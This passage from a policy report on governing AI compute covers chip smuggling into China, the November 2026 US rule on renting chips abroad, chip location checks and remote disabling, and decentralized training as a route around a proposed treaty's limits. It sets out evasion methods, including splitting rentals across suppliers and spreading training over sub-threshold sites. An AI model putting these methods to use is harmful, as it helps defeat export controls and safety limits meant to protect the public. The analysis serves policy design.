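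| H100e in both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(Medians of separate years do not add up exactly to the median of the total.)

About half of the difference comes from the kind of chip. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more H100s and fewer of the older A100s in 2024, and that about half of the chips in 2025 were Blackwells. All three estimates are compatible because their intervals are so wide. CNAS's runs from 17,000 to 772,000 chips for 2024 alone. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI modelled its estimate of dealers' sales on CNAS's method.

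Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade consistent with smuggling. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of the median estimate. The gap may overstate chip smuggling, because some of the servers may contain no restricted chips and goods that pass through a free-trade zone may never enter Malaysia's export figures. It also leaves out chips smuggled by routes other than Malaysia.

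More recently, according to Outlook India, The Information reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore had helped move about 240,000 chips into China, a claim that Reuters could not verify. That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate of the total. If the report is accurate, either smugglers have moved more chips than Epoch AI thinks, or journalists have uncovered a larger share of the smuggling than it assumed.

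### Renting chips abroad

A control on shipments applies when a chip crosses a border. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia sends data and instructions over the internet and receives the results, while the chips stay where their licence allows. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

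The customer also does not need a fast connection. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home. If a government later closes the data center, it stops further training there but cannot recover models already taken out of the country.

The available estimates suggest that renting is common. ChinaTalk puts the rented share of Chinese companies' computing power at about a fifth, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that it could reach a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips, so rented computing power is additional to that estimate. Both estimates of renting are rough, and the evidence about particular models is weaker. Singh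 also mentions a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips, smuggled them or done both.

BIS narrowed the gap in stages. In May 2025 it warned that training models for Chinese companies could violate existing rules if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A year later it clarified that exporters need a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, even if that company operates in another country (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). A Chinese cloud company therefore could not buy advanced chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian owner.

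### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS brought in a rule that covers the use of chips after export. It sets a limit in "total processing performance" (TPP), the measure of chip speed in American export law:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Under the US rule, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they have reason to know that the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million points of computing power to companies from China or other listed countries, such as Russia and Iran. A company counts as being from a listed country if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it nearly 16,000 points. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, a conversion that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US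 AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to TechCrunch.

WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, since the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed orders more than twice as large without a licence. But the limit is high by the standards of the MIRI draft. A Chinese company could rent enough computing power to exceed the draft's cap on training within weeks and still not come under the new rule.

The owner of a large data center cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which pool their resources, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Customers may be able to avoid the limit by dividing their orders. As the law firms describe the rule, BIS counts the capacity that each data center or linked group provides, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each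 of ten unconnected suppliers. It would then have to run separate jobs at each supplier or train one model across slow connections.

Renting through a front company offers less protection. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also applies if a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. To enforce this, BIS expects chip suppliers to obtain records of how a data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use.

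The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data center starts to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the present owner had no part in the original import. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that suppliers must warn their customers about this. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, which would let a Chinese online shop rent chips to rank its goods but not to train a language model.

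A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand for any purpose. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries and can add others to the list. It will judge each application partly by how well the country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS. American companies can still send chips to their own data centers there if the supplier files monthly reports.

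BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a worse status in the export control system, and it can blacklist foreign companies and people who take part in evasion. The United States can use these measures to put pressure on governments as well as companies, without their consent.

Malaysia reacted quickly. By the end of November, it had told data centers with advanced chips to follow the American rule, according to The Rakyat Post. By then, Nvidia had also reportedly asked its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. The pause shows how fast a dominant supplier can reduce new deliveries, but not whether data centers will disclose their Chinese customers or give them up.

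The rule could also fail in an American court. WilmerHale doubts that existing law allows BIS to regulate the sale of computing capacity, because BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it this power. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

### Location checks, registers and remote switches

The November rule depends on information from suppliers and data centers. A chip that could prove its own location would make physical diversion harder to hide. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

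greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Relaying the message through a computer in Malaysia would not help a smuggler, because the signal would still have to travel to Shanghai and back. To pass the check, the smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip and use it in Malaysia. The check is therefore only as reliable as the key's protection.

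A smuggler could also disconnect the chip so that it misses the check. A missed check is a useful warning, but chips also miss checks when they break or their owner shuts them down, and somebody has to visit the site to find out why. If such a check had been in use, Gigabyte might have learned within days that its rack had left Malaysia. But the check would not show that a data center was keeping its chips in Malaysia and renting them to a company in Shenzhen.

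The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks for chips under export control. In mid-November 2026, according to The Korea Times, senators were still working on proposals to have the Commerce Department track AI chips, to let Congress review licences for sales to China, and to press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

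A register of chips and their owners could help with both smuggling and renting. The Megaspeed case suggests how it would work, since the suspicion that 50,000 chips are missing comes from comparing the company's imports with Nvidia's count of the chips at Megaspeed's sites. Malaysia does not have this information for its territory. Its trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and has said that data centers will have to report their AI chip imports and power use. Owners could make false declarations to a register, so its value depends on someone counting the chips, as inspectors would under the MIRI draft.

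With remote disabling, a chip could require a new digital permit every few weeks and stop working, or slow down, if none arrived. A smuggler who disconnected the chip would soon find it useless. The supplier could also refuse to renew permits for a data center that rented chips to a prohibited customer. Remote disabling is the only one of the technical measures that could stop such rentals directly.

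It would also be the hardest to get buyers to accept. A government that used such chips in its hospitals or its army would be giving a foreign power a way to switch the chips off, and a hacker who broke into the permit system might be able to switch off everyone's. Countries that could buy Chinese chips without the feature would have a reason to choose them. A coalition that included both the United States and China could remove that choice by requiring the feature on all new AI chips. Even then, most existing chips would remain outside the system, and a state that held locked chips would have years to look for a way around the lock.

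### What the record implies for a treaty

The American experience is discouraging for a coalition that leaves China out. The leading chip designer was subject to American law, American allies controlled most of the other chokepoints in the chip supply chain, and the United States had four years to improve its rules. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 was smuggled. Chinese companies also rented additional computing power abroad. American policy was inconsistent too, as successive decisions on the H20 and H200 chips show. A coalition of many governments, each with companies that want to sell, might find it even harder to keep to one policy.

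The controls look more successful if their purpose was to preserve an American lead. The United States has received about seven times as much new computing power as China since 2022. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI considers it unlikely that smuggling involves the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap between Chinese companies and the largest American ones. A treaty with a low cap on training would have to meet a much stricter standard. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100e. If a coalition stopped 99% of that flow and one outsider obtained the remaining 4,800 H100e, it could still complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a week.

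But a treaty that included China would remove the main buyer in this trade. Dealers in Chinese cities can advertise online because they break no Chinese law. If Beijing had promised to keep unregistered chips out of the country, it could prosecute the dealers and order Chinese companies to stop renting computing power in Malaysia. Singapore would find it harder to ignore a rule backed by both Washington and Beijing than one made by Washington alone. The two governments would have to trust each other to enforce the treaty, and China would also have to control exports of Huawei's chips.

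The remaining outsiders would be poorer and have fewer companies through which to disguise purchases, so the total volume of smuggling would probably fall a great deal, but each outsider would still need just as many chips. Even at twice the normal price, 750 H100s would cost less than $50 million. The halt might also make chips easier to find, because companies in member states would own many that they could no longer use for large training runs. MIRI's proposed inspections are partly a response to this problem.

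A coalition that included China would therefore spend less effort tracing hundreds of thousands of chips and more finding purchases of a few hundred. The American record offers little evidence of how well governments can find such small purchases, because investigators have concentrated on large schemes. Epoch AI's central assumption is that, even with this focus, investigators miss three-quarters of the smuggled computing power, and small purchases are probably easier to hide.

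## What companies, groups and individuals can do without a state

Many buyers other than governments could afford a few hundred AI chips. What they could do with the chips depends on how many more they could get, whether they have the skill to train a new model, and whether any government would stop them.

### Four kinds of non-state actor

The largest AI companies have by far the most compute. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 probably exceeded the stock of any country except the United States and China. A company that wanted to escape a halt could move its staff, head office and model files abroad. Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but it built its product on other companies' models and had little hardware to leave behind. A frontier developer would have to leave its data centers and build new ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine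 Compute Governance?*, a MIRI report (Rahman, 2026), points out that such facilities are too large and use too much power to hide. The company could divide its chips among several sites, but each would still be enormous. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over about a dozen sites. The company would need a host government that tolerated it, and would then pose much the same problem as a non-party's national project.

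Smaller firms need less help. A Chinese hedge fund set up and financed DeepSeek, whose V3 model was trained with about three times as much compute as the MIRI draft allows. At the rental prices given earlier, a run of that size costs between $5 million and $6 million, not counting staff and experiments. Many companies and rich individuals could pay that, although few could assemble a team as good as DeepSeek's.

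Volunteers can also pool their computers. The largest such project, Folding@home, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak it performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second, roughly what 6,000 H100s achieve in practice.

No criminal or extremist group is publicly known to have trained a large model, though some have had enough money to try. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had assets that some estimates put at around $1 billion. It also recruited trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed, so money and scientific training do not guarantee that a secret group will master a difficult technology. Using a finished model is much easier than training one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

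| Actor | Documented scale | Could it train a new model? | Could it run or adapt one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company | 1.7 million H100e (OpenAI) | Yes, at the frontier, if a government tolerates it | Yes |
| Smaller firm or wealthy backer | 3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | Yes, behind the frontier | Yes |
| Volunteer network | 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second (Folding@home) | Yes, well behind the frontier | Yes |
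| Criminal or extremist group | No known large training run | Probably not | Yes, with a published or stolen model |

### Why training usually happens in one place

Folding@home could use home computers because each one worked on its own piece of the problem. Training a model is harder to divide. The simplest method gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different portion of the data. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce the model's errors. The groups then average their gradients and apply the result, so all copies are identical before the next step. Chips exchange these updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

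Data centers have special cables for this traffic. Links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second and links between servers carry tens, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what this would mean for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3:

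time per update = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed

Sending and receiving one update for 671 billion parameters, at 32 bits each, takes about eight days. The full run needs about 235,000 updates, so it would take more than 5,000 years.

### Training with rare synchronisation

Decentralized training, which links many separate groups of chips over the internet, became practical when researchers found that copies of a model do not have to be synchronized after every training step. In DiLoCo, a method published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, each site trains its own copy for many steps and then sends only the total change. The researchers went up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

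Sites can also compress their updates by sending only the largest changes, rounding them to fewer digits, and saving the rest for a later exchange. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, compressed updates about 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps, which together reduced traffic by a factor of more than 4,000. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, the same methods would cut communication time from 5,000 years to about fifteen months, and a site can keep training during much of that time.

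The savings have a price. Between exchanges, the copies learn from different data and drift apart, so their average is less useful than an ordinary update. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight costs as much performance as dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same, the extra compute needed for n sites is:

factor = 1.5^(log₈ n)

For 10,000 sites, the factor is about six. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with anything like that many.

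Each site in DiLoCo also needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. The start-up Pluralis Research avoids this by giving each participant only a few of the model's layers. Participants pass intermediate results to one another, which normally takes too much bandwidth, but Pluralis compresses these results about a hundredfold. This lets people contribute ordinary graphics cards.

### The largest runs so far

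Covenant-72B was the largest published run based on DiLoCo when Rahman reviewed the field in May 2026. The table compares it with an earlier run and with one that relied mostly on consumer hardware:

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 sites with eight H100s each |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 at a time with at least eight Nvidia B200s each |
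| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | About 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable chips could join. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Training data have improved a great deal since 2023, so this comparison cannot show how much the slow connections between participants reduced the model's quality. According to the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024.

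Training Pluralis-8B took 40 days. Avraham and colleagues report that computers joined the run 669 times and left 607 times, and that the pooled hardware was still 63% as efficient as H100s in a data center.

All three runs exceeded 10^22 FLOP, so the MIRI draft would have required approval and on-site inspectors for them. None reached the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft bans training, though Covenant-72B used about half that amount. Its participants would also have had to register their chips, because eight B200s equal about 18 H100e.

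These networks are only partly decentralized. In the Pluralis run, a single program admitted every participant, and Pluralis hosted the services that monitored the run and saved its results. Covenant-72B depended on a central validator to choose which updates to use, and on storage from the American company Cloudflare. A government could order such companies to stop. The police could also join a network that recruits openly, while one that recruited secretly would lose most potential volunteers.

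### How far volunteer networks could grow

The compute used in decentralized training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the largest decentralized runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers decentralized runs at frontier scale technically feasible but doubts that their developers will gather enough chips this decade.

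Epoch AI uses two older networks to estimate how large decentralized training runs could become. At Folding@home's peak speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the training compute of GPT-4. The machines that secure Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, enough to buy an AI data center able to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models, so the comparison shows only how much strangers will invest in a shared network if it pays them. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could carry out training runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025. If the runs grew twentyfold a year, they would reach that size in one to three years.

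A halt would make this growth more important, because the frontier would stop moving. Growing twentyfold a year, a network would close a 1,000-fold gap in a little over two years, and would pass the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban about three months after a run the size of Covenant-72B. But a halt would probably slow the networks too. Participants in Covenant-72B received rewards through a cryptocurrency system, and the parties could prohibit such payments as well as the training. The people who donated computing power to Folding@home were helping medical research, and fewer might donate to a project that their government called a threat to humanity.

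### The gap in MIRI's draft

An organised group with its own money could buy chips and spread them across many small sites, each below the draft's registration threshold of 16 H100e. The draft forbids this, because it treats chips that work together on one task as a single cluster wherever they are. But an inspector who found one small site might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger network.

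MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), published in April, summarised a study of how much such a network could achieve. Its author, Robi Rahman, had built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments. MIRI described the full report as forthcoming, and it appeared in May. In its simplest form, the simulator calculates:

useful compute = compute performed × a × b × c

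The factor a allows for rare synchronisation and costs between 2% and 10% of the compute in the cases studied. Compression, b, costs about 1%. Averaging many diverging copies, c, is by far the most expensive, with losses from 10% to 85%. Rahman assumed ordinary internet connections, sites below the registration limit and up to two years of training:

| Training compute | Rule that uses this threshold | Hardware cost | Efficient single-site run that gives the same quality |
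|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft (ban) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act (safety evaluations) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 (transparency and incident reports) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

A network could therefore exceed the draft's ban quite cheaply, but a run that nominally reached 10^26 FLOP would produce a model equivalent to one trained with about a fifth of that compute. Rahman thinks this measure is somewhat too harsh, because developers often prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

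The quality falls because small sites have limited memory. A developer gets the best model from a given amount of compute by balancing the number of parameters against the amount of text, at very roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who cannot fit more parameters into memory can use extra compute only to train on more text, with diminishing returns. The draft's original definition of a cluster limited the speed of the chips but not their memory. Rahman found that a site within that limit could still hold a model of up to 240 billion parameters. Trained with 10^25 FLOP, that model would process about 29 tokens per parameter, close to the efficient balance.

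MIRI has since added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, and a site must now register if it exceeds either limit. The largest model that fits in an unregistered site falls to about 91 billion parameters, and it would have to process around 200 tokens per parameter in the same run. In April, MIRI wrote that the change nearly doubles an evader's cost and requires five times as many sites. The full report gives the same increase in sites but estimates that a 10^25 FLOP model would cost only about 50% more.

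The April summary claims that the amendment closes the loophole, but Rahman's report says only that it makes evasion expensive and complicated. Each additional site requires more purchases and more technicians, any of whom might report the project. Rahman rates chip registers and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against non-state actors. This protection is strongest against very large runs, which need thousands of sites, and weak against runs just above the draft's ban threshold, which a group could carry out with only a couple of sites and a handful of staff.

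The estimates for large runs are much less certain than the estimate for 10^24 FLOP. Rahman's efficiency figures come from experiments that used at most 16 copies of a model with at most 16 billion parameters, while the largest simulated runs have up to 250 times as many copies. The simulator also assumes that the group has enough good training data. But Covenant-72B achieved far better compression than Rahman had originally assumed.

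The assumption of two years matters as well. Today a developer rarely trains for that long, because a run that starts later with better chips, methods and funding would overtake it. The longest worthwhile run lasts approximately

1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of methods + growth rate of spending)

where the rates are continuous. At current rates, this gives about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the MIRI draft, hardware would improve by 6% a year and methods by 50%, while spending would grow by 3%. The limit then rises to about two years. An agreement that slows AI progress therefore also makes it worthwhile for a group with few chips to keep training for longer. Long projects give investigators more time to find them, but Rahman calculates that even six-month runs would exceed the thresholds by a wide margin.

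### When gaming computers become a problem

The MIRI draft focuses on AI chips in data centers, where most of the world's AI compute is. Graphics cards in gaming computers perform the same kinds of arithmetic more slowly. Nvidia's RTX 4090, for example, is about a sixth as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Running at 40% of its peak speed for a year, one card performs about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, far too little to train a large modern model.

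Better training methods would gradually change this. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. The time until a year's work on consumer hardware could reach it is

years = ln(10^26 ÷ FLOP the hardware performs in a year) ÷ ln(yearly improvement in methods)

For a pool of 1,000 cards, the table assumes the 63% efficiency of the Pluralis run:

| Yearly improvement | 1,000 pooled cards | One card |
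|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 10 years | 24 years |
| 3-fold | 4 years | 10 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 5 years |
| 60-fold | 1 year | 3 years |

The dates for a single card are probably too early, because its 24 gigabytes of memory cannot hold a large model during training. Pooling cards avoids this problem by dividing the model among them. Monitoring data centers could therefore become insufficient years before anyone can train a dangerous model on one home computer.

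The parties could respond by registering graphics cards, but manufacturers sell tens of millions of them to gamers every year. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. This is one reason their draft also restricts research into better training methods. Barnett also thinks an agreement based on compute would probably be unworkable if one consumer card were enough, and considers progress in methods almost impossible to reverse.

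A frontier training run still needs more chips than any volunteer network has gathered, so some critics go too far, for now, in saying that compute is already the wrong thing to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control of all computing infrastructure. The paper also warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade if decentralized training keeps growing.

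### Laws that follow people abroad

Domestic law lets a government inspect a company's premises, seize its chips and prosecute its managers. A company or researcher who moves to a country outside the agreement escapes most of this, since police cannot make arrests abroad without the host country's consent.

A state can still regulate what its own citizens do abroad. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, it also required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Some American engineers at Chinese companies stopped work within days. American police could not arrest them in China, but most of them presumably wanted to return home one day, where they could be prosecuted.

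Article VIII of the MIRI draft would apply a similar rule to AI research, barring citizens and companies of member countries from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, equipping or otherwise enabling banned research anywhere in the world. MIRI says researchers who move to a country outside the agreement to do such work should know that they risk arrest. The ban on teaching and publishing would probably face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where the First Amendment protects scientific speech.

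Such a rule could matter a great deal because so few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. But the rule would not bind citizens of countries outside the agreement, and a determined researcher from a member country could renounce their citizenship or never return. Barnett adds that restrictions on people would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

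MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to do safer work, which would make it more expensive for outsiders to hire them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia did something similar by setting up a centre in Moscow that gave civilian research grants to tens of thousands of former weapons scientists. It worked partly because many of these scientists were poor. Leading AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, so a programme for them would cost far more per person and might not persuade those who believe in what they are building.

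### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Private suppliers have sold nuclear technology despite export controls. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took designs and a list of suppliers back to Pakistan and led its enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, he and a group of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

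A. Q. Khan's network bought parts from companies in several countries and sent many of them through Dubai, which made them harder to trace. A factory in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge components, apparently without knowing what they were for. Libya ordered enough parts for about 10,000 centrifuges and also received a design for a nuclear weapon. Western intelligence services eventually penetrated the network. In October 2003, officials intercepted a ship carrying Malaysian components to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

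Khan was never a purely private actor. He headed a government laboratory, which protected him for years, and historians still dispute how much Pakistan's leaders knew. His customers were also governments, which had the sites, electricity and staff to build an enrichment plant, though Libya never got one working. A supplier of AI chips or stolen model files could sell to a much wider range of customers, because a small company can use a few hundred chips and a stolen model works as soon as someone loads it. Intelligence services stopped Khan's deliveries to Libya, but Iran kept the technology it had already received. A government that caught an AI supplier late would similarly struggle to recover copied files.

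The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to refrain from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw their attempts to do so, and to control related materials and exports. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII, so it also binds states that never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The resolution already requires states to outlaw a group's attempt to make a biological weapon with the help of an AI model, but it does not cover training the model or selling AI chips.

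A Security Council resolution on AI, similar to Resolution 1540, could oblige states outside the agreement to police private developers on their territory. The five permanent members might accept it more readily than a general cap on training, since it would not limit their own governments' projects. They would have to decide what counts as a non-state actor. Resolution 1540 uses the term for anyone who acts without a state's lawful authority. Under that definition, a government could exempt a company by authorising its work, and private companies do most frontier AI development.

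Enforcement would also depend on each government. A Security Council committee reviews national reports on Resolution 1540 and helps arrange assistance, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish a state that passes a law and then ignores it. A government too weak to search its own territory could pass the required law while a private group trained a model there.

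## Inducing states to join

A government that joins an agreement promises to control the chips and developers on its own territory, which foreigners can seldom do for it. A state that considers only its own interests will make this promise when

benefits open only to members + penalties avoided by joining > what the state gives up

A state has reason to join an agreement only if it would be better off inside than outside. If the agreement makes a catastrophe less likely, outsiders are safer too, so this benefit is a reason to join only to the extent that the state's own membership reduces the risk further. The other members therefore have to offer something that outsiders cannot get, or penalize states that stay out.

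Some states would give up much more than others by joining. Under the MIRI draft, a country without leading AI developers would mostly promise not to do things it was not already doing, although it would have to admit inspectors. The United States and China would give up much of a large industry and a possible military advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies acceptance of intrusive monitoring as a key issue for any international restriction on ASI.

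The penalties for staying out usually grow as more states join. Suppose that joining costs a government 6 units a year and brings benefits worth 1, and that losing all of its export markets would cost it 10. If members buy a share m of its exports and would stop buying if it stayed out, the government joins when 1 + 10m is greater than 6, which happens when members buy more than half of its exports. A payment of 3 units for joining lowers that threshold to a fifth. Payments can therefore attract early members until trade restrictions are strong enough to bring in the rest.

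### Chips and computing power as a reward

Under MIRI's proposal, members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful purposes. Richer members would also give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. The coalition would ban imports of AI services from countries outside it and restrict their access to materials for making chips. If a country with many AI chips still refused to join, the coalition could add broader sanctions and visa bans. MIRI expects these measures to work because most such countries depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

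Governments already use chips to reward countries for accepting outside conditions. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two state-backed companies, one in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates, if they met security and reporting requirements. These conditions were mainly meant to keep the technology away from China, and did not cap the size of training runs. With that many chips, either company could exceed the MIRI draft's cap on training in less than a day.

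Chips are a risky reward for joining the agreement, because a state that later leaves may keep them. Access to a supervised cluster is safer, since the coalition can withdraw it at once. That also makes it worth less to the recipient, whose hospitals and companies would depend on the coalition's goodwill. Access is more attractive to a government that wants AI services for tens of millions of people than to one with modest needs, which could run published models on a few chips of its own without joining.

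### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. Belfield borrows the idea from Article III of the NPT, which lets members export nuclear material and equipment only under international safeguards. A state that failed to comply could regain access to chips by correcting the problem. Large training runs would be supervised but not all banned, so members would give up much less than under the MIRI draft.

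Belfield sets out four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity in a register. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers record every transfer, and auditors make random checks. If a chip disappears, its last recorded holder is responsible.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips, such as location checks and limits on how fast chips can exchange data.
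4. Members stop selling large quantities of advanced chips to states outside the International AI Agency.

The first three phases would improve existing export controls even if governments never agreed on the fourth. Members could also offer an intermediate reward by selling chips with limits on data exchange to a country they did not fully trust. These chips would be useful for running models but hard to combine into a large training cluster.

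Belfield expects the main chip-producing countries to join because they share concerns about dangerous AI and do not want a foreign "compute haven" to undercut their regulated companies. He expects other countries to join so that they can keep buying chips. He argues that refusing to sell chips to a country has a strong effect because chips go out of date within a few years. But old chips can still complete a dangerous training run, so losing access to new ones would hurt a government that wants a competitive AI industry much more than one that wants a single prohibited model. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if training methods improved greatly or developers could easily train across many small sites.

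### Certifying whole countries

Import bans could put pressure on countries that already have enough chips. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country might have to license training runs above 10^24 FLOP and data centers with more than 1,000 AI chips. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

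Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but it cannot punish anyone. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country's supervision falls short, and China and the European Union have related rules. A government that wants its airlines to fly to these markets therefore has a strong reason to meet the standards.

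Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Governments are often reluctant to impose trade penalties, which also hurt their own economies. Under this rule, a country that kept trading freely with outsiders would risk losing its own certificate. Members would therefore have to act together to avoid enforcement, rather than to achieve it as they normally do. But the rule would be difficult to apply to the largest economies. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, others might follow.

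The organization could also make membership cheaper for poor countries by inspecting companies on behalf of states that cannot afford their own regulator, while the home government would impose any penalties. A larger gap is that the plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep its certificate while its army trained a prohibited model.

The import ban would also be hard to enforce. Customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a car or a medicine which AI model was used to design it. Members could more easily block a foreign company's online AI service, which is the kind of import MIRI mentions.

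### What brought countries into the Montreal Protocol

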